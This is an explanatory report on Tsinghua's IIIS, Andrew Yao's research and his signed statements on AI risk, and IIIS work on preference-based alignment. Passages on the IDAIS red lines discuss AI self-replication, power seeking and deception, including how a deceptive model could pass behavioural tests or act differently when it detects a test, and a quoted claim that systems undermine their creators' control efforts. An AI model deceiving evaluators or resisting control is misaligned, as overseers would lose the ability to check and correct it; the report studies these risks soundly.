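# Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), Andrew Yao and AI safety in China

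## What is IIIS, and what does it do?

The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS, 交叉信息研究院) is a research and teaching institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its dean is Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a theoretical computer scientist who won the 2000 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. IIIS does research in computer science, quantum information and artificial intelligence. It also runs the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme that recruits heavily from China's mathematics and programming olympiads.

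Most of this work has little to do with AI safety. Readers who care about AI safety are interested in IIIS mainly because of Yao. He helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also counts him among the key figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. He has warned of risks including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some younger IIIS faculty work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. IIIS graduates do research at OpenAI, Tencent and DeepSeek.

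### Yao's science

Yao was born in Shanghai and grew up in Taiwan. According to the biography in *Welcome to Yao Class*, an older Tsinghua University page for applicants, he earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972 and another in computer science at the University of Illinois in 1975, then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and, from 1986, Princeton. His field is computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or communication any method needs to solve a given problem.

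In 1979 Yao opened up the subject of communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to work something out together when each holds part of the input. Only the messages count, not the calculations each person does privately. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a file of n bits and want to know whether the files are identical. To be certain, they can do essentially no better than have Alice send her whole file, but they can exchange far fewer bits if they accept a small risk of error. Alice reads her file as a whole number x, picks a prime p at random from the first n² primes, and sends Bob p and the remainder when she divides x by p. Bob divides his own number y by p and declares the files equal if the remainders match. When the files differ, he is wrong only if p divides x − y. That difference is non-zero and smaller than 2ⁿ in size, so it has fewer than n distinct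 prime factors, and the chance that Alice picked one of them is below 1/n. For files of a million bits, about 90 bits of message are enough, with a risk of error under one in a million.

Yao's principle, from 1977, sets limits on what that sort of randomness can achieve. Proving that no randomised algorithm can do well on every input is awkward, because there are so many ways to flip coins. Yao showed that, for a finite problem, two quantities are equal:

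min over R of max over x of E[cost(R, x)] = max over D of min over A of E[cost(A, x)], with x drawn from D

Here R ranges over randomised algorithms, x over inputs, D over probability distributions on the inputs, and A over deterministic algorithms. The left side is the average number of steps the best randomised algorithm takes on its worst input. The right side is the average number the best deterministic algorithm takes on the hardest distribution of inputs. A lower bound for randomised algorithms can therefore be proved by picking one distribution and showing that every deterministic algorithm does badly on it. For example, if a prize is placed uniformly at random in one of n boxes, opening them in any fixed order takes (n + 1)/2 tries on average to find it. Every randomised strategy must therefore take at least that many tries on average in its worst case.

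Yao's work on secure computation has probably reached furthest outside theory. In 1982 he posed the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to learn which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They could both tell a trusted friend, but Yao showed that cryptography can replace the friend. He later developed a more general method, the garbled circuit. One of the two, Alice, writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logic gates. She generates two random keys for every wire, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1. For every gate she makes a four-row table, with one row per combination of inputs. In each row she encrypts the key for the correct output, using the two matching input keys. She then shuffles the rows and sends the other person, Bob, the tables and the keys that encode her own wealth.

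Bob still needs the keys for *his* wealth. He gets them by oblivious transfer, which lets him receive one of two keys without seeing the other and without Alice learning which one he received. He can then open exactly one row per gate, and he works through the circuit until the last key gives the answer, yes or no, which he passes on to Alice. Everything he handles along the way looks like random noise. The basic version assumes that both people follow the rules, and protecting against cheating takes extra techniques.

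### How the institute grew

According to 最人物's *日薪5500元，中国最贵年轻人，挤入一个班* (2026), a popular profile of the Yao Class, the physicist and Nobel laureate Chen-Ning Yang telephoned Yao in 2004 and invited him to China, where research on algorithms and complexity barely existed. Yao gave up tenure at Princeton, sold his American house and moved. He had meant to train doctoral students, but he found that undergraduate computing education in China lagged behind what he knew from abroad, so he decided to start with undergraduates.

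The result was the Yao Class, which opened in 2005 as the Tsinghua University–Microsoft Special Pilot CS Class. Tsinghua's chronology of IIIS puts the first regular enrolment in 2006, although official alumni lists include students from the 2004 intake. Lou Tiancheng, one of those students, explains in Tsinghua's brochure for applicants, *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019*, that he had spent more than a year in the ordinary computer science department before transferring to the Yao Class.

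Yao also set up an Institute for Theoretical Computer Science, which some accounts date to 2005, though the university's chronology gives 2007. According to a notice from Tsinghua University (2011), the university established IIIS on 30 December 2010 and inaugurated it on 15 January 2011. IIIS began as an umbrella over the theory institute and a new Center for Quantum Information, along with a research centre shared with MIT and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

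AI became a focus later. Yao started the AI Class, a second undergraduate programme, in 2019. In 2020, a secondary-school edition of a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a separate research institute that Yao heads, was founded. A Quantum Information Class followed in 2021, and in 2022 IIIS merged all three undergraduate programmes into one, again called the Yao Class. In April 2024 Tsinghua founded a College of AI, also with Yao as dean. Meta-Guide's *China's orchestrated push to build an AI talent superpower* describes a college with two pillars: "AI Core", for foundational theory, robotics and new kinds of computing, and "AI+", for applications, including safety governance, public health, manufacturing and energy.

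These bodies are formally separate, but Yao leads IIIS, the College of AI and the Shanghai institute. IIIS faculty teach the undergraduate classes, and some also lead research groups in Shanghai. This overlap makes it hard to credit a piece of research to any one institution.

### Staff, money and companies

IIIS hires in the American manner. Many of its assistant professors are on the tenure track, working towards a review that decides whether they get a permanent post. At least 26 of the 32 people with biographies on Tsinghua University's IIIS faculty page, in a version from before autumn 2025, did their doctoral work in North America, most often at Berkeley and MIT. In the early years Yao interviewed teachers himself, according to 最人物. The graduate programme is about the size of a mid-sized university department. An undated description from Tsinghua lists 28 faculty, 205 doctoral candidates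 and 26 master's students.

IIIS is a unit of a state university and has no independence beyond that. A senior official of the university's Communist Party committee hosted its inauguration, and the speakers included a Ministry of Education official and Jiaguang Sun, then vice president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a main state funder of basic research. Sun mentioned "substantial support from the central budget" for Yao's team. Yao also served as a chief scientist in the 973 Program, a national scheme for basic research, and IIIS finished a 973 project on quantum networks in 2015. Companies are also involved. Microsoft lent its name to the original class, and Tsinghua University's introduction to IIIS mentions "deep industry-research collaboration" in support of "national strategic industries". None of the institute's introductory pages gives a budget, so the balance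 between state and company money is unknown. The institute's stated purpose is to serve national priorities in science, and the university's introduction does not mention AI safety.

The research is broad for such a small faculty. Among the theorists, Ran Duan works on graph algorithms, Yilei Chen on cryptography, and Yifan Song, a Yao Class graduate, on secure computation, a field Yao started. Luming Duan leads a large quantum group, and several colleagues build quantum hardware from trapped ions and superconducting circuits. Jianyu Chen, Huazhe Xu, Yang Gao and Li Yi study robots or the vision and learning methods that robots use. Hang Zhao, who came from Waymo, works on autonomous driving. Kaisheng Ma and Mingyu Gao design chips and computer architectures.

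Only one of the 32 biographies mentions AI safety or alignment, that of Kaifeng Lyu, a machine-learning theorist who was due to join in autumn 2025. Short biographies go out of date and understate side interests, so this count is a minimum. At least one more researcher has been added since: Xu Mengdi, a roboticist who joined in September 2025, has AI safety among her listed fields and trained at Carnegie Mellon's Safe AI Lab (听雨, 2026, *去年归国的徐梦迪，成了清华姚班班主任*). Safety is still a minority pursuit at IIIS, well behind robotics and quantum research.

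Some IIIS professors also run companies. Jianyu Chen founded Robot Era (星动纪元), which 大象财局's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026) places among the Tsinghua-linked firms in "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a robot body. Zhilin Yang, who is better known, is also on the IIIS faculty page, as an assistant professor. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi language models and had raised more than a billion dollars by December 2025, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Yang studied in Tsinghua's computer science department, according to 最人物, and not in the Yao Class, though press reports often call him a Yao Class alumnus. His link to IIIS is as a teacher, which is arguably more interesting to a reader concerned with safety, because it means the founder of a frontier model company is on Yao's staff.

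### The Yao Class

Most students enter through the science olympiads, and the rest go through a further selection. Tsinghua University's 2023 rules, *2023年清华大学计算机科学实验班（姚班）选拔方案*, required applicants to register for the national university entrance examination with physics as a subject. A panel of experts read the applications and chose whom to test, and those who passed still had to gain admission to Tsinghua in the normal way. For the 2026 intake, 听雨 relays a count of about 90 students, of whom some 66 had early places, mostly from competitions, and 24 were picked by IIIS from Tsinghua's new arrivals through a written test and interview. Around 27 of the 90 were top informatics competitors.

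Students spend the first two years on foundations and the last two on a specialism, which since 2022 has been computer science, AI or quantum information. All core specialist courses are in English. The original programme was very theoretical. The 20 core courses listed on the older *Welcome to Yao Class* page include cryptography, game theory, theory of computation and quantum information, but only two cover machine learning. Danqi Chen, who entered in 2008 and became a professor at Princeton, recalls in the 2019 brochure that the theory courses were about as hard as graduate courses abroad and had a lot of homework.

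Students start research early, with a supervisor from the first year and a research placement that takes up the whole of the fourth, at Tsinghua or at places such as Princeton, MIT, Microsoft Research Asia and Google, according to Tsinghua University's guide for 2022 applicants, *清华大学 2022 年“姚班”“智班”“量信班”报考指南*. By December 2023, undergraduates in the class were authors on 485 papers, and a student was the corresponding author or main contributor on 376 of them, according to the university's *2024 年清华学堂计算机科学实验班（姚班）报考指南*.

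Students can spend a semester abroad. The older page lists 12 exchange places a year: four each at MIT and Michigan, and two each at Aarhus and Waterloo. By 2022 the guide promised that every third-year student would spend a semester at a leading university abroad. The 2024 guide promises full funding for such a semester but no longer says that every student will go.

Published counts of the institute's graduates vary with their dates. The 2022 guide lists 495 Yao Class graduates, and the 2024 guide lists 587. The introduction to IIIS gives more than 600 undergraduate, 167 PhD and 85 master's graduates as of January 2024. The home page, also from Tsinghua University, gives 360 undergraduates and 660 graduate students, but the two labels appear to be swapped. Press reports from 2026 give about 750 in July and more than 840 in November. The difference is one year's intake, so the two counts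 may end with different graduating classes.

### Where the graduates go

The list of alumni is remarkable for a programme of this size. Tengyu Ma, a machine-learning theorist at Stanford, entered in 2008 along with Danqi Chen. Lou Tiancheng worked on driverless cars at Google and Baidu before he co-founded the robotaxi company Pony.ai. 陳 (2026) notes in *知彼知己* that Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, the three founders of the computer-vision company Megvii, all came from the class.

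Younger graduates work on language models. Lijie Chen researches mathematical reasoning at OpenAI. Shunyu Yao (not the dean, Andrew Yao) left OpenAI in late 2025 to become Tencent's chief AI scientist and take charge of its Hunyuan models. Wu Zuofan and Ren Zhizhou are at DeepSeek. All four appear in 凤凰周刊's *海淀最值钱的“土特产”* (2026), which remarks that personnel news from the AI giants now reads much like an alumni newsletter. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* describes graduates who advise on one another's projects and pool capital.

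According to a Chinese internet slogan, the Yao Class holds up half of global AI. 愛傳媒's *從OpenAI、DeepSeek到AI 北京清華「姚班」專出頂尖人才* (2026) rightly treats this as rhetoric, since the class makes up a tiny fraction of the world's AI workforce. Lists of famous alumni also leave out the hundreds of others.

Western studies of Chinese AI talent are more systematic, but they cover much wider groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started from a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were elsewhere. Yang of Moonshot is one of the ten, which suggests that a few returnees can matter a lot.

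So most of those who settled in America stayed, though fewer may be going. Between the 2019 and 2022 meetings, the share of sampled authors at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese ones rose from 11% to 28%. America still relies on Chinese talent. Qian's *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* cites Paulson Institute figures that in 2022 researchers from China made up 38% of the AI researchers at US institutions and Americans 37%.

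Tsinghua's own figures show the same trend. The share of its graduates who left to study in the United States fell from 11% in 2018 to 3% in 2021. Brookings' *How America lost the heart of China's top talent* notes that the share going to Britain did not fall, so the pandemic alone is a poor explanation. The South China Morning Post reported that the share of undergraduates going abroad for further study fell from 28% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

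None of these figures covers the Yao Class separately, and it is probably an exception. According to 最人物, most of its graduates go on to places like Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The 2024 guide counts 36 Yao Class graduates who held faculty posts, nearly 20 of them at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, but says the count is incomplete.

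## What has Andrew Yao said and signed on AI risk?

Since October 2023, Yao has signed or co-authored at least eight public texts on AI risk: the five IDAIS statements, an article in *Science* and two open letters. One letter calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. His interviews and speeches are milder, and in July 2026 he talked mostly about what AI will do for science.

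### In his own words

Yao gave his plainest account of the problem in July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main AI event, in Shanghai. Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reported his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, was arriving faster than expected. He thought this made safety more important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. He also said that several experts expect AI to become smarter than people once AGI arrives, and so hard to control, but in Jin's account he gave no probability of his own. He was hopeful overall, saying that nobody can predict what AI will do to society but that people everywhere could live better if safety governance is good. Jin paraphrases him throughout, so the exact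 wording deserves little weight.

Yao's remark about guarantees sounds the most like a complexity theorist's. Many methods in his field come with proofs. The file-comparison protocol described earlier, for example, has a proven error rate below 1/n for every pair of different files. Nobody can prove anything like that about a large language model, so developers test it instead. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of what users will ask, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about one in 1,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A model that answers a million questions a day could still give almost a thousand dangerous answers in that time. Even this limited confidence is no longer justified if users start asking different kinds of questions, or if the model behaves differently when it detects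 a test.

At the same conference, Yao also warned of a growing digital divide if a few nations or corporations dominate AI, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost.

A year later, again at WAIC, Yao shared a stage with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography. The warning in 中国新闻周刊's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026), roughly "Famous academician sounds the alarm", is about scientific careers, and the article does not mention loss of control. Yao expects AI to keep raising the standard for publishable research, and he thinks even MIT and Tsinghua will stay at the front only if their staff and students adapt quickly. He saw the crucial question as how people can form better teams with AI tools.

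His keynote the next day, on the power and limits of AI, was closer to safety. According to 胡 (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, Yao argued that even the largest AI model is still a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a lot of data attached, and so cannot solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If a program H could do it, we could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it doesn't. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

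Yao said that working out such limits was essential for safe and controllable AI. He may well be right, but the halting problem offers little reassurance, because people cannot solve it either and an AI system would not need to solve it to outwit them. It also makes regulation harder. Turing's argument still works if "stops" is replaced with "takes a forbidden action", so no checker can decide for every possible AI program whether it will ever misbehave. Proofs about particular systems are still possible if engineers build those systems with proof in mind.

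His other example was ElGamal, a public-key cipher that he described as proven to resist attack by any computer system, including AI. The proof shows only that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve a certain mathematical problem. Researchers believe this problem is hard for ordinary computers but haven't proved it, and a large enough quantum computer could solve it. Attackers also seldom attack the cipher itself when they can look for bugs in the software around it, and Yao had signed a statement about that danger three months earlier.

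MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts Yao among the prominent Chinese scientists who have voiced concern about AI's "deadly potential". That fairly describes what he has signed, but it is stronger than anything in his reported remarks from July 2025 or July 2026.

### How the dialogues began

Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, has a Turing Award, like Yao. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, has worked on AI control for years. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, as *Scientists Call For International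 Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) notes.

| Dialogue | Dates | Venue | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | Convened by the four founders |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
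| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Yao signed all five statements. Each is a consensus text, so his signature shows that he found the wording acceptable, but nobody outside the meetings knows which clauses he argued for. As a founder, though, he has more responsibility for the statements than an ordinary signatory. People from AI companies have also signed. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice.

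ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the Oxford dates. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) followed on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks. They already wanted governments to register the most capable models and to agree on red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do, but they did not list any specific red lines.

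### The five red lines, and whether anyone could check them

IDAIS published the list five months later in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories wrote that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and compared preventing this to avoiding nuclear war. They proposed five red lines and said the list was incomplete.

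The first says that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and this includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. Evaluators can test for copying by putting a model on a closed network with access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a spare server, then checking whether a working copy appears on the server. Improvement is harder to define. The signatories did not say, for example, whether a company's single instruction to its AI agents to write and run training code overnight counts as approval for everything they do before morning.

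Power seeking is the vaguest of the five. Under the statement, no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", but some increases are proper, as when an agent asks for more memory to finish a job. The statement sets no threshold of money, permissions or computing power beyond which a gain becomes undue, so an evaluator would have nothing to measure against.

Under the red line on weapons, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Researchers have a good way to test for this. They give one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. But the red line doesn't include a number for how much help counts as substantial. By 2026 the IDAIS signatories were citing controlled studies in which AI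 substantially helped people write virology protocols. Writing a protocol is some way short of designing a weapon, so nobody can say whether this help crosses the line.

The red line on cyberattacks rules out systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It is probably the clearest of the five, and evaluators can test for it on replica networks. It may also be the first to have been crossed. In London two years later, Yao and his co-signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. That is hard to reconcile with the line being uncrossed, but they did not say whether any system had crossed it.

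The red line on deception protects the other four by requiring that no system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross them. But a system good enough at deception to break this rule would also pass the test for it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model always passes. If a deceptive model passes half the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If it passes 99% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.9%. Behavioural tests can catch clumsy deceivers, but ruling out skilled ones would require some way to examine the model's internals.

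The replication, weapons and cyber red lines could become testable if someone supplied numerical thresholds, but the other two need more than that. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, has started some of this work with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their framework, described in Concordia's *Special Edition* (2025), has red lines and earlier warning indicators for areas including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against them.

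The Beijing signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. Both developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Losing market access would be a real penalty, but the large AI powers would have to agree to be audited, and getting that agreement is the main difficulty.

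### From Venice to London

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories focused on the mechanisms that the red lines lacked. They asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from competition over capabilities, and made three proposals.

First, national safety authorities would agree on emergency preparedness. An international body would bring them together and ensure that each country adopted model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" that trigger action at a set level of danger. In the long run, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

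The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, introduced early-warning thresholds set some way short of the red lines. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve it before any further training or deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Engineers treat nuclear plants this way, but the signatories admitted that the science needed to control such advanced AI did not yet exist. They did not say so, but if governments took the requirement literally, it would probably work as a pause for every model above the thresholds, because nobody could write a convincing safety case.

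The third proposal was about verification. States would need ways to check safety claims by developers, and eventually by other states, without exposing commercial or military secrets. The signatories suggested independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted new funds for verification research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, a less specific target than the one-third they had asked for in Beijing.

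Tianxing He, an assistant professor at IIIS who leads a group at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, also signed the Venice statement. He and Wei Xu, another IIIS professor, reportedly signed the Shanghai statement.

By July 2025 the signatories now treated loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. In the Shanghai statement, they claimed that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI found much of the content familiar from earlier statements but saw this sentence as a sign of greater urgency. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, and research on AI that is safe by design.

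The word "verifiable" addresses an obvious complaint about the Beijing red lines, that compliance would be hard to check. The red lines also changed in substance: three of the Beijing lines were about what a system is able to do, while the Shanghai ones cover actions that AI must never take. An inspector can test for a dangerous ability before release, but enforcing a ban on behaviour requires either reliably predicting what the system will do or monitoring it in use. The change may also be a concession to progress, since developers are unlikely to give up abilities that their models already have.

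The London statement was a bigger departure because its signatories turned to people who misuse AI, particularly "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the text in English and Chinese. The signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. That deadline, spring 2027, is the shortest of any IDAIS prediction. They did not say which capabilities they meant, so a generous judge could call the forecast correct after almost any serious attack. They also thought some damage was already likely, because preparation had fallen behind.

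To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, they proposed that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. Vetted defenders would get new models first, so they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them once anyone can download them. For biology, developers would filter dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight models, and governments would require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Oversight would be tiered, like laboratory biosafety levels.

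The phrase "red line" does not appear in the London text, and loss of control comes up only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The signatories probably picked the danger that was closest and easiest for governments to agree on, since neither the US nor China wants criminals shutting down its hospitals, though one could also read the choice as a retreat from the harder subject. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports Yao's signature prominently and keeps the warning about loss of control. The English version puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese version puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

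### The *Science* article and the open letters

Outside IDAIS, Yao's most substantial text is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in *Science* in May 2024. He is third of 25 authors, after Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Russell and Zhang are also authors. They objected that companies were racing to build AI systems that could act on their own, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked for one-third of research budgets to go to safety, as the Beijing signatories did.

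Their most useful idea was that governments should write rules in advance and tie them to capability milestones, since nobody can predict how fast AI will progress. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advances quickly and relax if it stalls. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Somebody still has to choose the milestones, and developers have a motive to argue that their models have not reached them.

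Yao was also a senior adviser to the first full International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio and published in January 2025. Advising on a report is weaker evidence of his own views than signing a statement.

The two open letters came in the autumn of 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names Yao among its first signatories. The organisers launched the letter on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The letter is less specific than the text Yao had signed in Beijing. The campaign's website gives examples of red lines, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions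 to scientists and diplomats.

The other letter goes further than anything from IDAIS. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is a single sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute lists Yao among the scientists who signed.

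That is in slight tension with his job leading an institute and a college that both work to advance AI. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the ban would cover only systems far beyond today's, and Yao seems to think these are some way off. Nine months after the letter, he told his Shanghai audience that current models cannot create new concepts and that AI will not replace an Einstein in the foreseeable future, as 胡 reported. If he is right, a ban would restrict his own researchers very little for now. His view that such systems are some way off is harder to reconcile with his remark in 2025 that AGI was arriving faster than expected.

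## What safety and alignment research do IIIS faculty do?

Five IIIS faculty members do research that bears on the safety of language models, but only three work mainly on preventing harm. Wei Xu tests whether AI agents take catastrophic actions, Kaifeng Lyu studies how models lose their safety training, and Tianxing He works on recognising machine-written text. Yi Wu has compared alignment methods in detail, but most of his work on language models is capability research, which makes models more skilled or cheaper to train. Safety researchers can use capability research, as can anyone else. Yang Yuan works on the theory of what models can learn and how they reason.

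### Yi Wu and learning from human preferences

Wu earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and first worked on systems in which several AI agents learn together. He co-authored OpenAI's 2019 paper on a hide-and-seek experiment in which simulated players taught themselves to build shelters and use ramps. He later worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to make a language model behave as people want.

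In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model writes, and r is the reward, a number for how much people would like that answer. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before RLHF. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, and is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is.

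The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and the first has a reward higher by 1. The first answer's probability rises to about 73% with β = 1 and above 99.99% with β = 0.1. A small β is therefore risky if the reward is wrong.

There are two common ways to get there. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the developer trains a reward model on the human comparisons, lets the language model write new answers, and adjusts it according to their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. Since the ideal model and the reward determine each other, the developer can write the reward in terms of the model and train on the comparisons directly. For a single comparison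 in which answer 1 beat answer 2, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, and by early 2024 it was leading on academic benchmarks. Wu's group thought its popularity was partly undeserved. The central example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data show only that answer 1 is preferred to answer 2. If the new model gives the first two answers probabilities a and b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. A model with probabilities 1, 0 and 0 therefore has zero loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which puts most of its weight on an answer nobody rated. The RLHF objective excludes the second model because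 answer 3 has zero probability under the reference model, and no reward can raise it.

The example proves only that DPO permits the bad solution, not that training will find it. Real language models also give almost every answer some tiny probability. But in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO has a related weakness, since its reward model can overrate answers unlike any that people compared. PPO's advantage is that the language model writes new answers during training, so the drift penalty applies to those answers too.

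The group then trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a public dataset of safety comparisons:

| Training method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Helpfulness was measured against a model that the dataset's makers had released, and other AI models did the scoring. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers in each round and a reward model labels them. This closes the safety gap, but it requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid, and the answers are still less helpful than PPO's.

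The difference was smaller in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 42 to 30, with 28 ties. The difference was largest in competitive programming, where a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and one trained with DPO solved none.

Xu and colleagues claimed that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, which is slightly too strong. On another set of coding problems, their smallest model did a little better with plain imitation than with PPO (30.0% against 29.4% at the easiest level). PPO is also easy to get wrong. A basic version with small batches cut the large model's score on easy problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, while larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4%. The models are several generations old, so the ranking of methods is out of date. The argument about unrated answers is mathematical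 and still holds. No set of comparisons covers everything a model might do, so part of its behaviour always depends on how the training method treats what the comparisons leave out.

### Faster training

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of computing power because it uses four large models at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts rewards. The models do different jobs, and dividing work among the processors in a way that suits one job slows down another. ReaLHF, later renamed ReaL, moves the models' parameters between processors as the jobs change, and automatically searches for a fast schedule. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *REAL* that it trained models of up to 70 billion parameters up to 3.58 times as fast as existing systems. The average gain over schedules based on the usual rules of thumb was 54%.

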